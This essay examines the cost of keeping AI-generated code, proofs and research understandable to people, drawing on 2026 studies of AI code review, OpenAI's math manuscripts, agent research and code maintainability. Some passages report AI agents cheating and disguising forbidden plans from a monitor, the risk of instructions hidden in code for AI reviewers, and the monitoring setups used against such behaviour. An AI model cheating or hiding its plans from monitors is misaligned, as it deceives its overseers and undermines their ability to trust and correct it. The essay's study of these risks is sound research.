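His evidence that agents find defects as well as people is weaker. He ran no new experiments, and he relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that users have already reported. An agent that can fix a reported bug may still fail to notice an unreported one. The main studies of AI review that he cites date from 2022 and 2023, so they do not show how well current agents review code.

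Another objection is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they always miss the same faults, 10% still get through. Monperrus accepts this risk and recommends combining different models and training them to admit uncertainty. But models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public code, so a team would need to measure how much their mistakes overlap. He also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to an AI reviewer in the code, a threat that human reviewers do not face and nobody has fully solved.

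The programmer Armin Ronacher objects on grounds of accountability. In *The Final Bottleneck*, he argues that if machines cannot be held responsible for what they produce, people need to understand it. He suggests, among other remedies, limiting how much code comes in, as some open-source projects do by automatically closing pull requests from people they do not yet trust. Monperrus's exception for high-risk and regulated code answers part of Ronacher's objection. Mandatory review may not answer the rest, since a person who approves a change without comment is accountable for it but may not understand it.

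The strongest objection to ending human review is that colleagues would share less knowledge about the code. Monperrus himself cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviews seldom find deep bugs and are valuable mainly for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. If so, ending human review would let few extra bugs through but would lose the main benefit of reviewing. Monperrus replies that agents can write better explanations than a busy colleague, and he suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the lost conversations. Reading explanations, pairing and mentoring would take up some of the hours saved, because people need to spend time on an explanation to learn from it.

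Teams can also have people review only the riskiest changes. If people reviewed a fifth of all changes and each review took the usual time, review would fall from 15% to 3% of the original delivery time. With everything else ten times faster, the team would deliver 8.7 times as fast as before, compared with 4.3 times if people reviewed every change. Someone would still have to identify the risky changes without reading them all, and the team would gradually lose its understanding of the code that people didn't review.

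## What does human understanding cost when AI does the research?

A researcher may want a result to be true, others to be able to reproduce it, and people to understand why it holds. Any of these can come without the others. A computer can confirm a proof that no mathematician has read, and a laboratory can repeat an experiment whose outcome nobody can explain. The legibility tax comes from understanding, because only understanding requires a person to follow the work. Mathematicians were arguing about this tax decades before language models existed.

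### Two proofs that people struggled to check

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computing. They showed that if any map needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list. They then used a computer to confirm that the smallest such map could not contain any of these arrangements, so no map needs five colours.

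People could follow that outline but not all the cases. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof and soon gave up, partly because they would have had to enter 1,476 arrangements into a computer. They found it easier to write a new proof of the same kind, with 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a formal proof, in which a program called a proof assistant checked every step, including the computer calculations.

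The proof of the Kepler conjecture took even more checking. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with some 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published it anyway in 2005. By then, Hales had started a project to write a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. More than 20 people contributed, and they finished in 2014.

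In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston argued that the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from a desire to understand why it was true, and that few people had really doubted it. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, which a count of theorems does not measure.

His evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field. He partly blamed his own papers, which did little to help others learn his way of thinking, and partly a rumour that he was using up all the good problems. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his methods, and the subject grew. This is one man's recollection,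 and the two fields differed in other ways, but it is plausible that producing many correct results quickly could slow a subject down in this way.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

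Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof, leaving about 216 for people to check.

Nobody seems to have counted how many manuscripts specialists have read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, looked at 30 in his own area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered only seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, the mathematician Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper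 on one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was kinder, noting that the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the two others relied on. The company also revised 14 manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

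Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but that rate is a poor guide to how many are wrong, because many may not yet have been read carefully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. The Lean proofs are the main confirmation so far that the papers are correct.

Anyone can rerun the Lean files, but outsiders cannot repeat the research that produced them, because OpenAI has released neither the model nor its prompts. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

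OpenAI had released earlier results in a form that was easier to understand. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs for another ten results, which are described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

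That kind of help is hard to provide for 372 families at once. Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to understand the main result in each family and explain it to colleagues. This figure is invented, and modest by the standards of the Kepler referees. The total would be 14,880 hours, or about eight person-years. At three hours each, the model would have needed 1,116 hours to find the results. OpenAI can announce a theorem without doing any of the work of explaining it, so most of that work falls on mathematicians who did not ask for the results. An independent advisory group of mathematicians called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of human understanding, in a statement that ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* quoted in Czech.

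### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

Automatic translation into Lean has greatly reduced the work needed to be certain that a proof is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If an hour of each kind of work used the same amount of computing, checking added about 19% to the computing needed to find the solution. Hales and his collaborators needed more than a decade to formalise and verify their proof. The two proofs are not comparable in detail, and Lean's users have since built a large library of formal mathematics that later proofs can draw on, but no plausible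 adjustment for these differences would close the gap.

However, Lean confirms only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, so a person still has to check that the statement means what the announcement claims. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins particle physics, exists as consistent mathematics. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean proof establishes a weak kind of existence which the official description of the million-dollar prize problem explicitly rules out. Lean can't determine whether he is right, so someone who knows the subject has to.

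The formal proof can also differ from the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the result holds may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. Kim and Lee's translator had the same weakness, since it could reach the solver's answer through different reasoning.

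Even when the two versions match, a reader can't see from a formal proof which of its ten thousand lines contains the idea that might work elsewhere. People who formalised proofs by hand often had to work that out. In 2020 the number theorist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem because he was not sure his proof was correct. He said afterwards that answering their questions had shown him what made the argument work. Automatic formalisation saves people this work, but they also lose what they would have learned by doing it.

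AI might supply the explanation too. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes the company Axiom, which pairs each Lean proof with one written for people. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanatory documents from it. Such documents may soon take almost no effort to write, but a specialist will still need time to read them and check whether they are right.

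### When agents run the experiments

Empirical research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. An experiment can run without software errors and still fail to answer the question, and usually only someone who understands the question will notice.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any submission.

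The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They asked AI reviewers for criticism over dozens of rounds, and no review recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study, and they finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

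Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. Their finding that a good check takes a lot of expert time seems likely to last. The graders could judge the work in detail because they had already spent months on the question, and even then a review took days. The agents' writing made this harder. The graders complained that it was dense and that they could hardly tell what mattered. Ordinary peer review takes less effort but is much less reliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

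Agents do much better when a score can replace an expert's judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single processor, and measured how much it narrowed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method.

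The researchers' ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which partly reflects luck. But the agents also cost far less, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher.

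Chen and colleagues took unusual care over legibility. Before training a model, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" that explained its method and the reasons for it, and it could not change the text after seeing the result. A separate monitor, also a Claude model, rejected any method whose code differed materially from the description. Their main results do not include a test of whether people could use the mini-papers to explain why the winning methods worked. One hopeful sign is that most methods belonged to families that specialists already know. On flattery, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own corrected answers.

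The methods grew more complicated and scored higher as each run went on. Among methods from the same stage of a run, however, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so the overall trend may not reflect a legibility tax. Agents told to keep their methods simple might have done about as well. An experiment could test this by running the search with and without a cap on complexity, and asking researchers to predict from each mini-paper where the method would fail.

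A readable description can also mislead. The study detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the eight reached the top three in its run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI-written work could mislead people even without cheating. In research where success is hard to define, the work could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe a system was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research.

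Daily practice at OpenAI falls somewhere between these two experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents, and used an AI classifier to sort them by how long a person would need. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be anything from a one-line reminder to a new experimental design, so the figure does not show how many hours people spent. It does suggest that someone was often following the work closely enough to see that it needed correcting.

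### Is prediction enough?

Some scientists would be content with results that work, even if nobody can explain them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists can use, though it doesn't show how proteins fold. Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane's research in 1971. If doctors had insisted on an explanation first, patients would have gone without a useful drug for seventy years. On this view, careful testing gives users enough confidence, and a cure should not be delayed until someone understands it.

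The history of aspirin also supports the opposite view. Once researchers knew that the drug blocked an enzyme, and later that the enzyme came in two forms, they could design new painkillers that acted mainly on one of them. They would not have known to look for such drugs from a record of aspirin's effects, however accurate. Understanding also helps people judge when a prediction will fail, while testing can only show this for the conditions it covers. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, passed every test in the laboratory but failed when the temperature changed.

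In the net tax, later discoveries count toward S, the savings from legibility. They are easy to leave out because they come years later and usually benefit someone other than the laboratory that paid for the explanation. A company that publishes a correct but baffling proof gets credit immediately, and nobody notices the theorems that a clearer proof might have suggested.

The size of that loss depends mainly on who makes the later discoveries. If AI systems can build on their own results, a subject could keep advancing after people had stopped following it, and Thurston's worry would apply only to the human part of mathematics. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts built on others, which is how one wrong sign invalidated three papers. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were weakest at the tasks that later discovery depends on, such as recognising a dead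 end and choosing a better question. While people still have to make those choices, even true results are of limited help to them if they don't understand the results.

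## Does understandable code pay for itself?

A program, unlike a proof, usually has to be changed after it is finished, because customers want new features, laws change, and suppliers update the software it depends on. Before each change, somebody has to work out how the existing code behaves. Code that is easy to follow saves some of that effort every time, and over several years the savings, S, could exceed the gross tax.

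*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia et al., 2018) is the best-known measurement of this effort. It recorded the computer activity of 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours and found that they spent about 58% of that time on comprehension, which included reading tutorials and documents as well as code. The often-repeated figure of about half is much weaker evidence because it goes back to 1970s surveys of mainframe programmers. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) still describes comprehension as the largest use of developers' time but gives no figure. None of these figures describes a team whose agents write most of the code.

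### Comprehension debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to borrowing money, because it speeds up work now and slows it down later. The term "comprehension debt" extends his metaphor to code that nobody on the team understands, which slows the team down when somebody has to change or repair it.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, 18 of whom also used such agents in their daily work. One said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people "have started to give up" reading them. The code runs, so the team moves on to the next feature. Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt there was no choice but to carry on. A third said the problem surfaces when a developer wants to reorganise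 the code and has "no way to begin".

Part of the difficulty was the code. Interviewees complained that agents add conditions to functions that are already too long, and leave the old version of a feature beside the new one. One interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places.

The interviews don't show how common these problems are, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. But the interviewees build coding agents for a living, so they have little reason to exaggerate the agents' faults. The amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of the debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that someone can delegate heavily and still check and understand the results, while a single opaque component can create a large debt if everything depends on it.

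Comprehension debt may never come due, because a person may never need to understand the code. Suppose a developer needs one hour to understand a change while it is fresh, and someone new to the code would need three hours next year. Reading it now saves time on average only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that a person will have to understand it later.

### Authors and strangers

Oertel and colleagues tested whether people understand code less well when a chatbot helps them write it. Their 35 participants, a mixture of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot. The experimenter then planted errors in both methods and, without warning, asked the participants to find them. On average they found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone, and finished 20% faster. The chatbot had significantly reduced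 their writing time, but those who relied on it heavily and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

These participants had only a single method to understand, and they saw their code again within the same session. The loss may be greater with agents, which do more of the work. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. Students who used a coding agent scored substantially lower than chatbot users on questions about their own code.

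These experiments measure what the code's author remembers, which doesn't help other developers who have to work on it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested developers who hadn't written the code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. The two phases involved 151 people, 95% of them professionals.

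The second group took about as long, and wrote code of similar quality, whether or not AI had helped with the program they inherited. Any difference was too small or uncertain to detect. In the first phase, AI assistants had cut the median completion time by 30.7%. On this evidence, AI assistance saved time without creating extra work for the next developer.

However, the experiment took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used code completion and chat. They probably read much of the code they accepted, which is no longer true of a developer who merges 10,000 lines a week. The lead author also works for CodeScene, a code-analysis company, and the experiment measured code quality with CodeScene's own metric. If the result still holds, comprehension debt has less to do with how code is written than with how little developers learn about the code they submit as their own.

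### Clean code and coding agents

Human-written, clean and legible code are three different things. An experienced programmer can write tangled code, an agent can write plain code, and code can satisfy every style rule while its purpose stays unclear. Most of the remaining experiments vary who wrote the code or how clean it is, then measure how well agents work with it. They only partly support the case for legible code, because no person in them has to understand the code.

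In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared two versions of each of six repositories (projects' complete collections of code) by having agents make three clean repositories messier and clean up three messy ones. The two versions behaved identically, but one broke far more of the rules in SonarQube, a program that flags faults such as duplicated code and deeply nested functions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials.

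The agent did no better on clean code, passing 91.3% of the hidden tests compared with 92.1% on messy code. But on clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

The savings varied widely. With the clean code, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens on tasks that involved several modules, but 1.8% more on tasks in one dense region of code, because the clean version spread the same logic over more functions. One large saving came from a program that translates machine instructions into readable text. The messy version handled every instruction in two functions hundreds of lines long, while the clean version used about ten named helpers for each function. The agent could search for the right helper by name, so it read 35% fewer tokens.

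The average saving is not much larger than the noise. On six control tasks, where the relevant code was identical in both versions, the agent read 3.8% more tokens in the clean repositories. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and they chose the repositories, wrote the tasks and defined cleanliness by SonarQube's rules. However, they also reported that clean code made no difference to success, which a company interested only in advertising would probably have left out.

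### Do agents struggle with code that agents wrote?

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeThread, a method for comparing human and agent code. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and removed the contents of the functions each task involved. An agent rewrote those functions, and they kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests. The agent then attempted the original task twice, once on the rewritten code and once on the human code.

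The agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from about 45% to 32%, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes to professional software. Each attempt ran only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. The largest gain, 6.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, amounts to one task out of 16.

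Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases where only one of the two versions led to success. Standard measures of the inherited code's length and complexity did not predict which one. The clearest clue in the code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, an agent's function might quietly substitute a default value where the human's would report an error. Such a change raised by 83% the odds that only the human version led to success. The line that makes the substitution may be readable, so tidying the code would not remove the problem. But an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change.

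*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through three successive changes to the same project. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the later changes both from the developers' code and from the code the agent had left.

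The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from a developer's. The gap was 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass. In about two-thirds of cases the agent's starting code already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with all the tests passing. When the starting code passed all its tests, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind broken behaviour, but that agents' code, when it works, is as good a starting point as a developer's.

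CodeThread seems to contradict this, because its rewritten functions passed their tests and still caused trouble. The size of the changes may explain the difference. The typical change in SWE-Maintain was 17 lines long, whereas CodeThread's largest drop came on changes that spanned many files. Both studies may also have found the same thing, since a function that hides an error is broken even if nobody wrote a test for it.

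In one SWE-Maintain project, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The human developer had defined a missing name once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Then new code relied on the definition, and the agent's version failed eight of ten tests. A reviewer who understood the reason for the original fix might have noticed the omission, but a style checker would not have flagged it.

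A much larger comparison may settle some of this. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to have agents redo old fixes, drawn from about 628,000 issues in mature open-source projects, and to compare how debt builds up over successive releases. They have published their design but no results. They plan to measure debt mainly with static analysis, which scores code without running it, but such scores failed to predict the trouble in CodeThread.

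### When does cleaning pay for itself?

Trivedi and Schmitt do not report what it cost to clean their repositories, so the break-even point depends on an assumption. Suppose cleaning uses as many tokens as 20 ordinary tasks and saves 7.5% of the tokens on every later task. It pays for itself after n tasks, where

0.075 × n = 20, so n ≈ 267.

A team whose agents complete five tasks a day in that code would break even in about 53 working days. At one task a week, it would take five years. The other rows of the table use the savings in input tokens that Trivedi and Schmitt measured.

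| Type of work | Saving per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction-translating program | 35% | 57 |
| Tasks across several modules | 10.7% | 187 |
| Assumed average | 7.5% | 267 |
| Median task | 4.5% | 444 |
| Tasks in one dense region | −1.8% | Never |

The calculation also assumes that the code stays clean. If each later task reduces the remaining saving by a fraction d, the total saving can never exceed 0.075/d tasks' worth of tokens. At d = 0.5%, it levels off at 15, so the team never recovers the 20 it spent. This is a realistic worry. In research by Orlanski and colleagues, cited by Trivedi and Schmitt, agents that repeatedly extended their own programs ended up with code 2.3 times as long as human-maintained equivalents. A team that asks for clean code from the start may avoid most of the cleanup, but it still has to keep the code clean.

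Where people still do some of the work, tokens cost less than their time. Assuming $5 a task, cleaning the code costs $100 and saves about 38 cents on each later task. If the cleaner code saves an engineer one hour at $100, that covers the cost without any token savings. But we can't tell from an agent's token bill whether it will save that hour.

### Repairing failures

Understanding is worth most during an outage, when engineers are searching for a fault and customers are waiting. Suppose an outage costs a company $1,000 an hour, and two engineers at $100 an hour each need five hours to repair it. If they could work 20% faster, as Oertel and colleagues' participants did with their own code, they would save an hour and the company would save $1,200, twelve times the cost of the cleaning.

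The outage figures are invented. The 20% comes from an experiment on short methods and also reflects familiarity with the code, which cleaning up the code does not provide. Someone who knows the system has to be available when it fails, and keeping that person available costs far more than $100 in tokens.

Teams can also end many outages without understanding them, by rolling back to the last version that worked. But rolling back doesn't repair customer records that a fault has been corrupting for months, and the team has to work out which records are wrong and why. Legible code is therefore more valuable in a system that stores balances or medical histories than in one that displays a web page and can safely restart.

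### Short-lived code and AI maintainers

A script that moves data to a new system once, or a prototype that a team will throw away next month, has no future tasks in which cleaner code could save tokens. If the code in the example had only 50 tasks ahead of it, cleaning it would have to save 40% of the tokens on each one to break even.

AI maintainers weaken the argument even for code that lasts. Some of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed no longer try to understand a bug. They give it to an agent and run the tests on the result. One interviewee proposed keeping only the specifications, tests and supporting systems, and regenerating the program when it needs to change. If agents do all the maintenance, the human part of S disappears. That leaves only the modest token saving from clean code, which a company can get even if nobody reads the code.

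Practitioners are not yet convinced that returning maintenance to AI works. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 people who build coding agents, and 53.9% rated it effective, the lowest score of the 12 practices in the survey. Regenerating the software scored 67.1%. Both approaches depend on tests that cover everything users care about, and in the scheduling library a gap in the tests stayed hidden until two changes later. Agents in SWE-Maintain could not see the tests they were breaking, so a team that runs every earlier test after each change should do better, though it would still miss behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

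A team that cannot read its own code also depends on its agent's supplier. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that an update to the underlying model could make a system better or worse overnight, although the team had changed nothing. People who understand the code can take over when the agent fails, so the value of their understanding depends on how often that happens. Suppose an agent repairs 99 faults in 100, and the remaining one takes engineers 80 hours if they don't know the code and 20 if they do. Knowing the code saves an average of 36 minutes per fault, and is worth keeping up only if doing so takes less time than that. If the agent repairs 999 faults in 1,000, the saving falls to less than four minutes.

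## Does the cost rise as AI surpasses human experts?

Each measurement of the legibility tax comes from one generation of AI systems. If the tax grows as those systems surpass human experts, a company that can afford it now may not be able to in five years. The argument that it will grow has three premises:

1. More capable systems search through more designs, so they find better ones.
2. People can follow a shrinking share of the designs those systems find.
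3. People still read and reason at the same speed.

If all three hold, the best design should move further ahead of the best legible one, which raises the gross tax.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for controlling AI agents in large companies, gives the argument a mathematical form. It uses a rule from cybernetics, the study of control systems, which says that an overseer's responses must be at least as varied as the behaviour they regulate. Each extra agent, tool or permission adds to the variety of behaviour, while human mental capacity is fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". But the rule covers only behaviour that needs regulating. A manager checking whether an agent paid the right supplier can ignore most of the steps it took. The framework also assumes that people will have help, and proposes dividing the agents among teams that each oversee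 their own.

### Why the shrinking share matters most

A bigger search doesn't raise the tax by itself. Suppose that searching ten times as many designs improves the best one by 10 points, and that 1% of designs are legible but otherwise typical. Choosing only from the legible designs is like running a search one-hundredth the size, so the best of them scores 20 points below the best overall. The gap is the same whether the system searches a million designs or a trillion, because a larger search also finds better legible designs. If the legible share falls to 0.1%, the gap grows to 30 points. In this model, slow reading matters mainly because it shrinks the legible share when better designs are also longer.

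However, legible designs may not be typical. Thompson suspected that engineers miss circuits like his because they restrict how parts interact so that they can understand the design. If the very best designs depend on those interactions, the tax could grow even while the legible share stays constant. The tax can also disappear where performance has a limit. For example, sorting three numbers takes some minimum number of instructions, and once a readable program reaches that minimum, no future system can write a shorter one.

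There is little evidence that the share is shrinking. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that most players, particularly non-experts, often can't take in the sequences of moves that chess engines recommend. This shows a gap between engines and ordinary players, but not that the gap is widening.

### Reasons the tax might not grow

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A computer may need years to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with suitable software can multiply them together and confirm the answer in a moment. People's slow reading matters much less when a result comes with a short test like this. Chess moves seldom do, because confirming that a move is best means considering the opponent's good replies, which is most of the work of finding it. Code can be just as hard to check, since a reviewer looking for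 a hidden fault has to rule it out everywhere. And a short test gives people confidence in a result without helping them understand it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to doubt that the legible share must shrink. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that for most physical systems, the information that matters at a distance is far simpler than the system itself. For example, an engineer checking whether a gas tank will burst needs the temperature and pressure of the gas but can ignore its individual molecules. He also proposes that many kinds of minds and machines will learn approximately the same summaries. If he is right, even a very capable AI would reason largely in concepts that people already have.

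In a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objects that different languages, cultures and academic fields already produce different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. Today's language models share many concepts with people, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis because they learned from text and pictures that people made. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, formalises proofs of several of its results but criticises the programme's methods, progress and relevance to alignment. Shared concepts would also not be enough to keep every design legible, because a machine could combine ten thousand familiar parts in a way that nobody has time to work through.

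More capable systems may also explain their work better, which would let people understand more designs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and argues that automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI tools can help people understand research and intervene in it, but automated research may also need more oversight, and a company may decide not to pay for it.

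### Olah's conjecture

The legibility tax would rise, fall and rise again as models improve if a conjecture by Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team at the time, is right. Evan Hubinger describes the conjecture in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), and cautions that the account is his own interpretation. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat more capable models are harder to read because they can't represent the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Legibility then improves until models reach about human level. Beyond that, Olah expects their concepts to remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

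Olah's evidence for the middle of this curve was that stronger image-recognition networks tended to have clearer concepts. He found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models also became both more capable and easier to interpret when they were enlarged without adding connections. There is less evidence for the final decline. Reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor do not clearly support it, because they concern what the model writes down, and a model with perfectly familiar concepts could write less.

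Hubinger thinks the predicted final decline in legibility may come from assuming that people read the model unaided. With AI assistance, he argues, legibility might keep rising or level off. But even crisp concepts take time to read. Olah imagines translating a network into code that people could understand, and accepts that the code might be as large as the Linux kernel. If it ran to 30 million lines, reading it at the 400 lines an hour assumed for the Bun port would take 75,000 hours, or about 40 person-years.

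### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test of whether people can understand superhuman ideas, because it became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted some of its ideas and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters.

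They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal signals, and used an optimisation method that favours directions involving few signals. They then kept an idea only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games, and if a second AI that lacked the idea could learn it from examples.

Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried four new puzzles for each idea. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues published.

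| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

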